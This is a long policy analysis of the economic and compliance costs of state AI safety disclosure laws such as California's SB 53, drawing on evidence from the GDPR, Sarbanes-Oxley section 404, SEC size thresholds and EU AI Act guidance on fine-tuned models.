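**Limits on using data** are absent from the state laws. A laboratory can publish its safety framework and keep training with the same data and chips. Under the GDPR, 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue, because they could no longer use personal data as freely. Such limits probably explain a large part of the falls in apps, suppliers and deals, but none of the studies cleanly separates their effect from the cost of paperwork. This is the main reason not to apply a figure such as the 26.1% fall in deals to a disclosure law. The closest AI equivalent would be a law that restricted training data or capped the size of training runs.

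There are two partial exceptions. Safety frameworks are binding, so a framework that promises extra safeguards for a dangerous model could delay that model's release. The EU AI Act's duties on copyright and training data might also lead a cautious developer to leave disputed material out of its training set.

The GDPR evidence on **legal uncertainty** partly applies to AI disclosure laws. The GDPR requires "appropriate" security measures without specifying them, and national regulators interpret it differently. Firms seem to have responded to the legal risk as much as to the rules. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites with a small share of European visitors cut more suppliers than those with a large share, possibly because a fine could be based on their worldwide revenue. California's law is also vague in places, but a developer can usually tell whether it has passed the compute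 threshold, so an exempt start-up has less reason to doubt that it is exempt. For a large company, California's maximum fines are also much lower than the GDPR's.

Investors might still avoid exempt start-ups if they expect the thresholds to fall. The GDPR offers only limited support for this worry. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the published version of the investment study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, found considerably smaller effects after the law's adoption in 2016 than after it began to apply in 2018. The exception was consumer-facing start-ups, whose deals had already fallen significantly before 2018. If investors reacted only mildly to a law that was certain to take effect, they would probably react even less to one that might never pass.

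**Customers' preference for large suppliers** could carry over to AI, though customers would have less reason for it. A website can share legal responsibility when a supplier breaks the GDPR, so it has good reason to choose one with a large legal department. The state AI laws do not make a customer liable for its supplier's missing safety framework, although a cautious buyer may still ask an exempt developer for one. Johnson and Shriver, in *Data minimization & concentration*, distinguish this preference from two other advantages of size: large firms have more resources for compliance, and consumers may consent more readily to companies they recognise. The consent explanation has no equivalent in the AI laws, and the website data did not support it even for the GDPR.

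### The case for the comparison

Critics of AI regulation often treat the GDPR as a warning. In the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye links the GDPR to fewer new apps and greater market concentration. He argues that the EU's AI Act repeats the pattern with broad obligations, heavy fines and high fixed costs, and that American states risk copying it. Reason Foundation's *The tension between tech competition and regulating privacy* suggests that the conflict between privacy rules and competition is probably "the tip of the iceberg" for technology regulation.

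This argument is somewhat persuasive even though disclosure laws do not restrict data. Legislators wrote the GDPR to protect privacy, but it unintentionally helped Google gain market share because thousands of websites were trying to reduce their own legal risk. Legislators who write AI laws may be no better at predicting how other businesses will react.

Laye still wants Congress to require public safety protocols and prompt incident reports from "the handful of entities training the largest models", and to protect whistleblowers. His proposal is close to SB 53. He objects mainly to differences between state laws and to broad laws such as Colorado's, which covers ordinary businesses that use AI for important decisions.

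The comparison is stronger for the EU's AI Act, which has no revenue test and, like the GDPR, sets a maximum fine that is very large for a small firm. Under the GDPR, a company with €2 million in revenue could be fined ten times that amount. But a quarter of the 1,730 GDPR fines that Demirer and colleagues collected were below €2,000. If regulators are as lenient with small AI providers, those firms will probably spend more on lawyers and paperwork than on fines.

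## Evidence from company reporting rules and size thresholds

American securities law is a closer parallel to the AI disclosure laws than the GDPR is. It requires companies to publish information but leaves most business decisions to them, and its requirements are lighter for small companies than for large ones. Economists have had two decades to measure its effects. Many of its duties begin at a fixed size, so economists have been able to study whether companies stay small to avoid them. The GDPR gave researchers little chance to do this because it has no revenue threshold.

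The most disputed provision is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts, and to publish their conclusion every year. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test the controls as well and report on the managers' assessment, a step known as attestation.

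Section 404 does not prescribe particular controls. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, describes it as a rule that forces disclosure and relies on investors and courts to respond. A company can keep a system that its auditors consider weak, as long as it discloses the weakness. SB 53 takes a similar approach to safety testing. Few companies chose to accept a bad report, and the share of auditors' opinions that were adverse fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Companies were therefore paying to fix their controls as well as to report on them. An AI developer that has to disclose limited testing may also decide to test more, which would raise both the cost of the law and its benefit.

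The parallel is limited because a company can avoid section 404 by staying off the stock market, whereas a developer can avoid the AI laws only by training smaller models. Section 404 also applies to thousands of companies and draws on a large auditing profession, and AI safety has no comparable profession yet.

All public companies must provide the managers' assessment, but whether they also need attestation depends on their size, measured mainly by public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) sets out the rules as of June 2025.

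| Public float | Yearly revenue | Auditor attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Below $75 million | Any | No |
| $75 million to $700 million | Below $100 million | No |
| $75 million to $700 million | $100 million or more | Yes |
| $700 million or more | Any | Yes |

Newly listed companies can be exempt for up to five years even if they fall in the third row. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, added the revenue test only in 2020, to spare companies such as biotechnology firms that have a high market value but little revenue.

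### What section 404 cost small and large companies

When section 404 took effect in late 2004, the SEC let companies with a float below $75 million postpone compliance. Companies just above and just below that line were otherwise much alike, so Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared them to isolate the effect of the rule. According to Coates and Srinivasan, Iliev found that complying raised audit fees by 86%, though another paper puts Iliev's estimate at 98%. The 86% increase was about $528,000 for the average company in the comparison, or about 0.4% of its $135 million market value in one year. Iliev also found that complying companies reported their earnings more conservatively, and that compliance on balance reduced the market value of small firms.

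This is strong evidence of a cost, but it comes from the most expensive year. Auditors and companies were still learning the rules, and in 2007 the audit regulator replaced its first standard with a lighter one. Coates and Srinivasan cite a survey in which Fortune 1000 companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on the first year of compliance. Similar surveys found that total direct costs were 15% to 40% lower in the second year and fell by about another quarter after the 2007 changes. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for attestation. Some of the early spending was also overdue, because a 1977 law already required public companies to have adequate controls and many did not. If the costs of the Illinois audits fall in the same way, the first bills in 2028 will be higher than later ones.

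Small companies paid more in proportion to their revenue. The figures below, from RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, compare median audit fees as a share of 2004 revenue for companies that filed a report on their controls and those that did not.

| Market value | No report on controls | Report on controls | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.79% | 1.14% | 0.35 |
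| $75–250 million | 0.35% | 0.56% | 0.21 |
| $250–500 million | 0.26% | 0.40% | 0.14 |
| $500–700 million | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.10 |
| $700 million–$1 billion | 0.12% | 0.25% | 0.13 |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.06 |

The difference is about six times as large for the smallest companies as for the largest. It only roughly measures what section 404 added, since the companies that filed reports may have differed in other ways. Much of the small companies' disadvantage also existed before the rule. In 2003, the smallest group paid 0.64% of revenue for audits and the largest paid 0.07%, a ratio of about nine to one. The ratio was about the same among companies that reported on their controls a year later.

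The GAO found a much smaller increase than Iliev's 86% among companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. The median company's audit fee rose by $80,000 in the year before the change, $219,000 (13%) in the year of the change and $47,000 in the year after. Some companies pay their auditors to start testing before they lose the exemption, which may explain the first increase. In a separate analysis that held revenue constant, companies subject to attestation paid 19% more for their audits than exempt ones. The GAO used fewer than 100 companies and warns that its results do not represent all public companies, but the smaller increase fits the evidence that the rule became cheaper to follow.

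Companies also pay for internal compliance work, on top of auditors' fees. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, which the GAO cites, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on this work, and companies with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. As the GAO concludes, smaller companies pay less in dollars but more in proportion to their size.

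An audit can become more expensive without any change in the law. A member of one company's audit committee told the GAO that its auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The committee member blamed the audit regulator's growing demands. The regulator replied that its standard had not changed since 2007 and that its inspections had been consistent. The same dispute could arise in Illinois, because its law leaves auditors to decide how much evidence of compliance is enough.

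A firm's age may matter as well as its size. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen (2025) presented evidence that attestation may reduce both young firms' investment in innovation and its results, and argued that such indirect costs can arise at firms of any size. A revenue threshold would not protect a young developer that grows very quickly.

### Lighter disclosure for newly listed companies

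In 2012 Congress also reduced the duties of newly public companies. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act created a class of "emerging growth companies", originally those with less than $1 billion in yearly revenue and now, after adjustment for inflation, less than $1.235 billion. For up to five years after its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, such a company needs no auditor attestation. It can also publish two years of audited accounts instead of three, disclose less about executives' pay and adopt new accounting standards later. It loses these benefits early if its public float reaches $700 million.

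Congress hoped that lighter duties would persuade more companies to go public. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) cites a 2015 finding by Dambra, Field and Gustafson that IPO activity rose somewhat after the Act, but the GAO calls the effect on the number of IPOs unclear. There is stronger evidence that companies that went public anyway saved money, and one study in the GAO's review found that these companies spent more on research and development.

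Investors got less information in return, and some of the cost came back to the companies. The GAO describes three studies of this effect:

- A 2017 study found wider bid-ask spreads for emerging growth companies. The spread is the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, and it widens when they are unsure what the share is worth.
- Another 2017 study found more underpricing, meaning that companies sold their new shares for less than the market then paid for them, than at similar companies that went public before the Act.
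- A 2021 study found that emerging growth companies paid lower fees to the banks that sold their shares, but lost more through underpricing.

Exempt companies' accounts also seem to be less reliable. In 2014–2016, an average of 4.0% of emerging growth companies a year had to correct a material error in their published accounts, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies subject to attestation and 1.5% of the largest. Young companies may make more mistakes regardless of the exemption, so the exemption is not necessarily the cause. Other exempt companies had a rate of 2.5%, slightly below the mid-sized group's.

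Investors who receive less information can protect themselves by paying less for the shares. Most of the people whom a catastrophic AI failure might harm are not the developer's customers or shareholders, so they cannot protect themselves this way. An exempt AI developer therefore has less reason to publish safety information voluntarily than an exempt public company does to hire an auditor.

In May 2026, the SEC proposed extending the lighter treatment to most public companies. The full duties would apply only to companies that have a public float of at least $2 billion, up from $700 million, and have reported publicly for at least 60 months, up from 12, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. All other reporting companies would get the accommodations that smaller and newly listed companies have today. Goodwin's *SEC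 Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) reports the SEC's estimate that 80.8% of current reporting companies would fall into the lighter category. A narrower draft House bill from 2025 would have raised the float limit for "smaller reporting companies", which already have reduced disclosure duties, from $250 million to $500 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* (2025).

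### Companies that stayed below $75 million

A size threshold spares small companies a cost but gives them a reason to stay small. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, examined whether companies stayed small to keep their float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, below $75 million. The SEC checked a company's float once a year, on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. A company could lower its float by reducing its share price or the number of shares that outsiders held.

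Their comparison group consisted of companies that had already crossed the line. These had little reason to shrink back, because a company could leave the larger class only if both its float and its revenue stayed below $25 million for two years. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman then checked whether the difference between the two groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the rule existed. A 2008 draft by Gao and colleagues gives these results for June 2003 to December 2005:

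| Behaviour of companies below the line | Change, in percentage points | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Had a float below $75 million a year later | +8.5 | 77% |
| Made an acquisition | −2.2 | 9.8% |
| Paid cash to shareholders | +1.9 | 9.8% |
| Reported higher earnings than a year before, in the quarter of the test | −5.4 | 50.6% |
| Share of company news that was bad, in the quarter of the test | +28.9 | 22.2% |

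Companies with a float of at least $45 million, which were most at risk of crossing the threshold, reacted more strongly in several ways. Their chance of paying cash to shareholders rose by a further 3.2 percentage points, and they cut investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. The results on acquisitions and earnings are only marginally significant, and the result on bad news comes from 175 observations.

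Ewens, Xiao and Xu, by contrast, found no significant change in investment when they compared companies just below three SEC thresholds with companies just above them, in years with and without the rules. Companies just below the thresholds had borrowed more and paid out more cash. They also released more bad news in the quarter when their size was tested, but not in the next one. The disagreement matters because a company can stay below a threshold by replacing shares with debt and still build the same factory, whereas cancelling the factory would leave the economy poorer. Both papers show that companies avoided the thresholds, but whether this reduced real investment remains unsettled.

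The SEC's thresholds are also easier to avoid than a revenue test. A company can push its share price down for a few weeks and then let it recover, but hiding a year's sales is harder. Ewens and colleagues studied the $700 million float limit for emerging growth companies rather than the $1 billion revenue limit, partly because revenue is much harder to manipulate.

### How economists infer a cost from bunching

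Companies may stay just below a size threshold to avoid the cost of a duty that applies above it. Economists call the resulting excess of firms bunching, and they can use its size to estimate the duty's cost without asking companies what they spend. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) applied this method to three thresholds in *Regulatory costs of being public*. The 2022 draft of the paper explains the steps.

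The researchers plotted how many companies had each level of public float in years when a threshold applied. They compared this with the same curve for years when it did not, which showed what the distribution would have looked like without the rule. The two curves matched at sizes where no rule began. At the actual thresholds, the years with the rule had more companies just below the line and fewer just above it.

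The third step was to find the marginal firm, the largest company that would still shrink to avoid the rule. Any larger company would have to shrink so much that complying would be cheaper. The estimate uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of companies at or below each size. Bunching creates a bulge between the curve with the rule and the curve without it, and the area of the bulge reveals how far the marginal firm shrank:

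Δe = √(2A / f₀)

A is the area of the bulge, f₀ is the share of companies that would normally fall within each $1 million of float near the line, and Δe is the marginal firm's reduction in float. The formula treats the bulge as a triangle with a base of Δe and a height of f₀ × Δe. As an invented example, suppose 0.2% of companies normally fall within each $1 million of float around the $75 million line, and the bulge has an area of 0.4. Then Δe is √(0.8 / 0.002), or $20 million, so companies that would have had a float of up to $95 million shrank to stay below the line. Ewens and colleagues also estimated about $95 million for this threshold. A further correction allows for companies that would like to shrink but cannot.

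In the fourth step, they worked out what shrinking cost the marginal firm. A company that replaces shares with debt ends up with more debt than suits it, and earlier research had estimated how much value this destroys. The marginal firm is indifferent between shrinking and complying, so the two must cost it the same. The draft gives these estimates:

| Public float threshold | What begins above it | Marginal firm's normal float | Implied yearly cost |
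|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | Section 404 and earlier filing deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million | Loss of emerging growth benefits | $838 million | $713,000 |

To extend these costs to companies of other sizes, Ewens and colleagues used survey data to estimate that a company with a 1% larger float spends 0.456% more on section 404. A company ten times as large therefore spends about 2.9 times as much, which is about 70% less relative to its size. If AI compliance costs grew with revenue in the same way, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay about eight times as much as one with $500 million, and the smaller developer would pay about twelve times as large a share of its revenue. If the whole cost were fixed, the smaller developer's share would be a hundred times as large.

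In the published version, the three sets of rules cost companies near the thresholds 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value and cost the median public company 4.3%. Under other assumptions about how costs change with size, the cost for the median company ranges from 2.1% to 6.3%. These percentages measure total future costs, not yearly ones. The draft's equivalent figure, 4.1%, is the present value of all future costs at a discount rate of 7%, which corresponds to about $293,000 a year for a company with a float of $102 million, or 0.3% of the float.

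The method has an advantage over surveys, because companies that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate their costs. In an SEC survey, companies with a float of $75 million to $250 million reported a median section 404 cost of $510,000, four times the bunching estimate for the marginal firm at $75 million. Exaggeration may not explain the whole gap, because the bunching figure subtracts any benefit of compliance, such as cheaper capital, and the surveyed companies were mostly larger than the marginal firm. Bunching also reflects managers' preferences, which may differ from the company's interests. Gao and colleagues point out that some managers may dislike strong controls because the controls limit managers' freedom.

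Regulatory costs had little effect on whether companies went public, even at 4.3% of market value. According to Columbia Business School, they explain only about 7.3% of the decline in American IPOs, and the growth of private funding probably matters more. Many companies considering an IPO were small enough to be exempt from the most expensive rules at first, and could expect to be much larger by the time those rules applied.

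Researchers can't yet use bunching to measure the cost of SB 53. Columbia Business School notes that the method does not work for brand-new regulations. It also needs a smooth distribution of many firms, and there are only five to ten large developers.

### The French rules at 50 employees

A threshold can do more harm when the cost of exceeding it rises with the firm's size. Many French labour laws apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates that the cost of these laws is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimate uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and a model in which better managers run larger firms.

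The estimated loss was 3.4% of GDP, assuming wages could not fall freely. If they could, more people would stay in work and the loss would be 1.3%. Workers lost most, large firms lost less, and small firms gained. This is probably because firms above the size threshold hire fewer people, which holds wages down, and firms below it can pay those lower wages without taking on the extra duties.

The French figures do not apply to the AI disclosure laws. A tax on labour makes every additional worker more expensive, so it discourages growth long after a firm has passed the threshold. A safety framework costs about the same at $600 million in revenue as at $900 million, so the framework gives a developer little reason to stop growing once it has decided to pass the threshold. The French rules also affect firms throughout the economy, whereas the state AI laws could lead only a handful of developers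 to limit their growth.

### The $500 million line

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how the state laws might affect a developer close to the revenue threshold. Suppose that becoming a large frontier developer adds $2 million a year in costs, and that the developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue. Growing from $500 million to $505 million would bring in $1 million of profit but add $2 million in costs, so the developer would do better to stay at $500 million. It would break even at $510 million and come out ahead only above that.

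In general, the range in which growth fails to pay is

x = K / m

The table shows the width of that range for different values of K, the yearly cost of crossing the threshold, and m, the profit margin on additional revenue.

| Yearly cost of crossing | 5% margin | 20% margin | 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $40 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| $5 million | $100 million | $25 million | $10 million |
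| $20 million | $400 million | $100 million | $40 million |

With a cost of $2 million and a margin of 20%, the range is only 2% of the developer's revenue. A fast-growing company would fall within it only by chance. A company that expected its revenue to grow from $300 million to $600 million would have to turn away $100 million in sales, and lose $20 million in profit, to save $2 million. If it did, it would face the same choice the next year, with even more growth to give up.

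Many AI start-ups lose money, so their current profits are a poor guide to what growth is worth to them. Their investors care more about future sales. If investors valued such a company at ten times its yearly revenue, giving up $10 million in yearly sales would reduce its value by $100 million. A developer would more plausibly move revenue between years than give up sales. If it were on track in December for $503 million in yearly revenue, it might ask a customer to wait until January to sign a contract, which would put off the duties for a year at little cost. Splitting the company in two would not help, because the threshold counts the revenue of affiliates.

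The range could widen if other states also require audits. The cost of crossing, K, already includes the Illinois audit. If auditors could not reuse each other's work, four more audits at the illustrative price of $480,000 each would add about $1.9 million a year to K and nearly double the range.

Liability could matter more, although the current civil penalties add little to the expected cost. A developer that expected to pay one $1 million penalty every five years would count it as $200,000 a year, which would widen the range by $1 million. But if a legislature made it easier for victims to sue large developers than smaller ones, insurance and legal defence could cost many millions of dollars a year. If they cost $20 million a year, a developer with a 20% margin would have a reason to hold its revenue at the threshold unless it expected to earn more than $600 million in revenue.

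A cost that rises with revenue would also have a larger effect. If large developers had to pay 1% of all their revenue, the range would be about $26 million wide at a 20% margin, and they would still pay 1% of every dollar earned beyond it. New York and Illinois could create a small cost of this kind if they split their administrative fees among developers according to revenue.

Expectations about future laws could also widen the range. Gao and colleagues suggest that some companies stayed below $75 million partly because they thought later rules might exempt small companies at the same threshold. New York and Illinois have already copied California's $500 million threshold. A developer that expects more states to impose duties at that threshold has a stronger reason to stay below it than the current laws provide.

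Avoidance may be easier at the compute threshold, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. If an exempt company with more than $500 million in revenue planned a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations, it could cut the run by 5%, stay exempt and probably lose little performance. Cutting a planned run of 5 × 10^26 operations by four-fifths would put it at a serious disadvantage to competitors that made no such cut. The company would also have to keep every later model below the threshold and count any fine-tuning towards the total. A developer with less revenue has hardly any reason to do this, since its duties above the threshold are light.

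No AI developer is publicly known to have limited its compute or revenue to avoid these laws. GPT-4.5 may have fallen below the compute threshold, but OpenAI trained it before California passed SB 53. Outsiders would struggle to detect such avoidance because many private companies publish neither their training compute nor their revenue.

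## How costs can reach developers the laws exempt

Nearly every AI company is exempt from the state disclosure laws, so a small indirect cost for each could add up to more than the large developers pay directly. If 10,000 exempt companies (an invented number) each spent $5,000 because of the laws, the total would be $50 million, compared with about $14 million for ten large developers to carry out the illustrative tests and audits priced earlier.

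### The Little Tech argument

Staff at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argue that laws aimed at large companies also burden "Little Tech", the firm's name for start-ups and open-source developers. In the strongest form of this argument, the burden can reach a start-up even if no regulator ever contacts it. A customer may refuse to sign without a safety document, or the company whose open model the start-up builds on may stop releasing models. a16z says that Little Tech has the fewest ways to avoid the costs of state AI laws, because it can't easily withdraw a product from one state or pass the cost on to consumers. Perault's *AI Model Facts* adds that a start-up may not have a compliance team or even a general counsel, and that disclosure is expensive when mistakes carry penalties.

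A small developer could also lose its exemption if a law counts what other companies spent training the same model. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, point out that one company may do the initial training, a second may refine the model on curated examples, and a third may improve it through feedback. They give the example of a model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made by adapting Meta's Llama. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but the research that both companies did to make it possible may have cost close to $1 billion.

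Legislators have since dealt with part of this. Appenzeller and Perault asked for thresholds based on revenue, and all three states now use one for their main duties, though at a much lower level than the examples the two favoured. New York's original act also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model using a larger one. The 2026 amendment removed that provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Instead of broader disclosure, Perault proposes a short fact sheet with items such as the release date and supported languages, and thinks companies of any size could produce it. California's basic transparency report covers much the same items.

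Some of a16z's evidence concerns different laws. It cites a study that found the EU's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%, but that law covered the small companies directly. In *The Evidence Gap* (2026), Ramaswamy and Perault, also writing for a16z, complain that judges rarely have systematic data on the costs or benefits of state laws. A similar lack of data weakens a16z's case, since there is no public data on what exempt firms spend because of the disclosure laws.

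| How a cost could reach an exempt firm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The firm modifies a large model and becomes a covered developer | The legal texts make this unlikely for ordinary modifications |
| Customers, investors or insurers ask for safety documents | Predictions about AI, and a documented parallel in EU sustainability reporting |
| Large developers release fewer open models | No known case under the disclosure laws, and one related case in Europe |
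| The firm pays a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt | Follows from how the laws work, but nobody has measured the cost |

### Modifying somebody else's model

Few start-ups train a large model from scratch. Many fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Under SB 53, a lightly modified copy of a frontier model is also a frontier model, because the computing power used in the original training run counts towards the copy's total.

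A company that modifies another developer's model is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, in the wording reproduced by AGORA. *More on SB 53* concludes that companies customising someone else's model have no duties. A reader commenting on that post disagreed, asking why the original training run would not count when the act says to include it. The more cautious compliance guide on JD Supra tells companies to list every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative computing power used, without separating their own share from the original developer's.

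The post's reading is probably right, because the reader's would give almost no purpose to the words about what "the person" has used. If a court took the stricter view, a start-up would become a smaller frontier developer with only light duties, while a bank with more than $500 million in revenue would owe the full set of duties for the same modification. The ambiguity is therefore a bigger problem for large companies outside the AI industry than for start-ups.

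The EU's test is more explicit. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a modified systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

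Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open model that has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. The start-up uses 1 billion tokens of legal documents. A common approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The original training took about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^21.

| Test | Threshold (operations) | Amount counted, as a share of the threshold |
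|---|---|---|
| EU, a third of the original compute | 4 × 10^25 | 0.015% |
| EU, if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.18% |
| California, start-up's own computing only | 10^26 | 0.006% |
| California, original training included | 10^26 | 120% |

Because N is the same in both runs, the EU's main test depends only on the amount of data. The start-up would have to fine-tune on more than 6.7 trillion tokens to become a provider. At the earlier estimate of about $80 million for 10^26 operations, the start-up's fine-tuning costs around $5,000 in computing, and reaching the EU threshold would cost $32 million.

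Actual modifications also use far less compute than the original training. *Position* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions derived from Meta's Llama 3 took 1 to 500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The original training took 7.7 million GPU-hours, so the largest modification in that range used about 0.0065% as much. The 7.7 million covers two sizes of the model, so the share for either one alone would be higher, but still far below a third.

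The few companies that pass the EU threshold normally have to document only their own changes and the data they added. If they modified a systemic-risk model, however, they take on all the duties for that class, whatever their revenue, and must notify the European Commission. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet its criterion, but that more may do so as developers use more computing power to make them. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

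### Requests from customers and investors

Customers could ask an exempt company for a safety framework even though no law requires one. Mintz's *California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's guide for founders and investors, predicts that parts of SB 53 will appear in purchasing checklists, contract warranties and investors' due diligence. Mintz also expects practices such as red-teaming and protection of model weights to become normal across the industry. The prediction is plausible, but Mintz gives no example of a start-up that received such a request, and the firm advises start-ups, so it benefits if they prepare early.

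Some customers do make such requests. The JD Supra guide says that suppliers often commit by contract to AI standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and the international body ISO. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documents such as model cards from companies selling them large language models. That instruction implemented an executive order on political bias in AI, so it would exist without SB 53. Answering such requests is a real cost for a start-up, but the disclosure laws don't cause all of it.

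Even modest requests can be expensive for a small company. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in revenue receives 20 questionnaires a year and spends ten hours on each, at $100 an hour. It would spend $20,000, or 0.4% of its revenue, compared with the 0.3% that a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend on the illustrative tests and audit. If one important customer insisted on a full safety framework that cost $100,000 to write, that alone would take 2% of the start-up's revenue.

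A duty on large companies can spread in this way, as happened with EU sustainability reporting. A directive adopted in 2022 requires large companies to report on their environmental and social effects, including those in their supply chains. To complete their reports, these companies sent questionnaires to suppliers too small for the directive to cover. The original directive included a limit meant to prevent this, but it applied only to what the official reporting standards could require, so buyers could still ask for more. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to let suppliers with up to 1,000 employees refuse to give information beyond what a voluntary standard for smaller companies contains.

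The AI laws give large developers much less reason to send questionnaires. A frontier developer reports on its own models, whereas a manufacturer can't report its supply chain's emissions without asking its suppliers. Start-ups are also usually the large developer's customers, buying access to its models. The developer might ask for documents from the small firms that help it comply, such as outside evaluators and security contractors. Most other start-ups would get questionnaires from their own customers, which have no duties under the disclosure laws unless they train frontier models themselves.

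Because insurers pay when something goes wrong, they could have a stronger motive to require exempt developers to adopt an SB 53-style framework. No insurer is publicly known to have made this a condition of coverage, so for now this part of the argument is conjecture.

### The supply of open models

Start-ups that build on open models depend on other companies to publish the weights. If disclosure duties made large developers stop publishing them, these start-ups could lose much more than they would spend answering any questionnaire.

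The duties themselves give developers little reason to stop publishing model weights, because the paperwork costs about the same for an open model as for a closed one. SB 53 requires the same transparency report whether a developer publishes a model's weights or sells access to it online. The framework has to cover security only for unreleased weights, and developers report the incidents they discover.

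There are two possible exceptions. *More on SB 53* asks whether a developer would have to update its report after an unrelated company or an anonymous user substantially modified its model. The act ties the report to "deploying" the modified version, so the duty probably falls on whoever releases that version, if it falls on anyone. The post proposed a one-sentence clarification before the bill passed, but the enacted text does not include it, so a cautious lawyer might still consider this a risk of publishing weights.

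The second exception arises because the framework is binding. Suppose a developer promises to maintain certain safeguards on any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It can do that on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the safeguards away. The developer would have to withhold the weights of such a model or publish a weaker promise. Withholding them might be the caution that legislators hoped for, but start-ups would still lose access to them.

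The European Commission interprets "open" strictly when applying the EU's documentation exemption for open models. A model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, or if it is free for academics but not for businesses. A start-up that plans to earn money from its model in one of these ways has to budget for the full documentation.

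For volunteer projects, it may be unclear who should do the reporting. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* argued, in response to the 2024 federal reporting proposal, that many open projects have no clear owner. The Commission's guidelines say that the coordinator of a joint project is usually the provider. The question matters less under the state laws, because someone has to pay tens of millions of dollars for a training run above their threshold.

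No developer is publicly known to have withheld model weights because of the three state laws. The closest case is from Europe, where Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming Llama models that handle both text and images in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied companies based in the EU the right to use those models directly. Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was mainly about training on personal data, so this is evidence about privacy law more than about safety disclosure. But it shows that a large developer may respond to legal uncertainty by withholding an open model, and that local start-ups then lose a supplier.

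The cost to a start-up of losing an open model would depend on the alternatives. Training its own replacement for the model in the earlier example would cost about $96 million, so it would have to choose another open model or pay for a closed one. If it processes 100 billion tokens a year, and an open model costs $1 per million tokens to run while a closed one costs $5, switching to the closed model would add $400,000 a year, twenty times as much as the questionnaires. These prices are invented, and a competing open model of similar quality would remove most of the loss. Losing access to open models has the largest potential cost of the ways the laws could hurt exempt firms, but there is no direct evidence for it.

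### Finding out whether a law applies

Every exempt company has to confirm that it is exempt. For the state laws, the JD Supra guide says this means estimating the compute behind the company's models, checking the group's revenue and comparing both with the thresholds. A company that has never trained or modified a model can do this in minutes. One that fine-tunes a frontier model may want a lawyer's advice on the definition of a frontier developer. Five hours of advice at $500 an hour would cost $2,500, or 0.125% of revenue for a company that takes in $2 million. The company would pay for advice again when another state passed a law with different wording, or when a lower threshold or cheaper computing brought it closer to being covered.

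The question is harder in the EU because a start-up can reach the lower threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If the price of computing is the same at every scale, a run of that size costs about $80,000. A start-up that trains such a model is not exempt and has to work out which duties apply.

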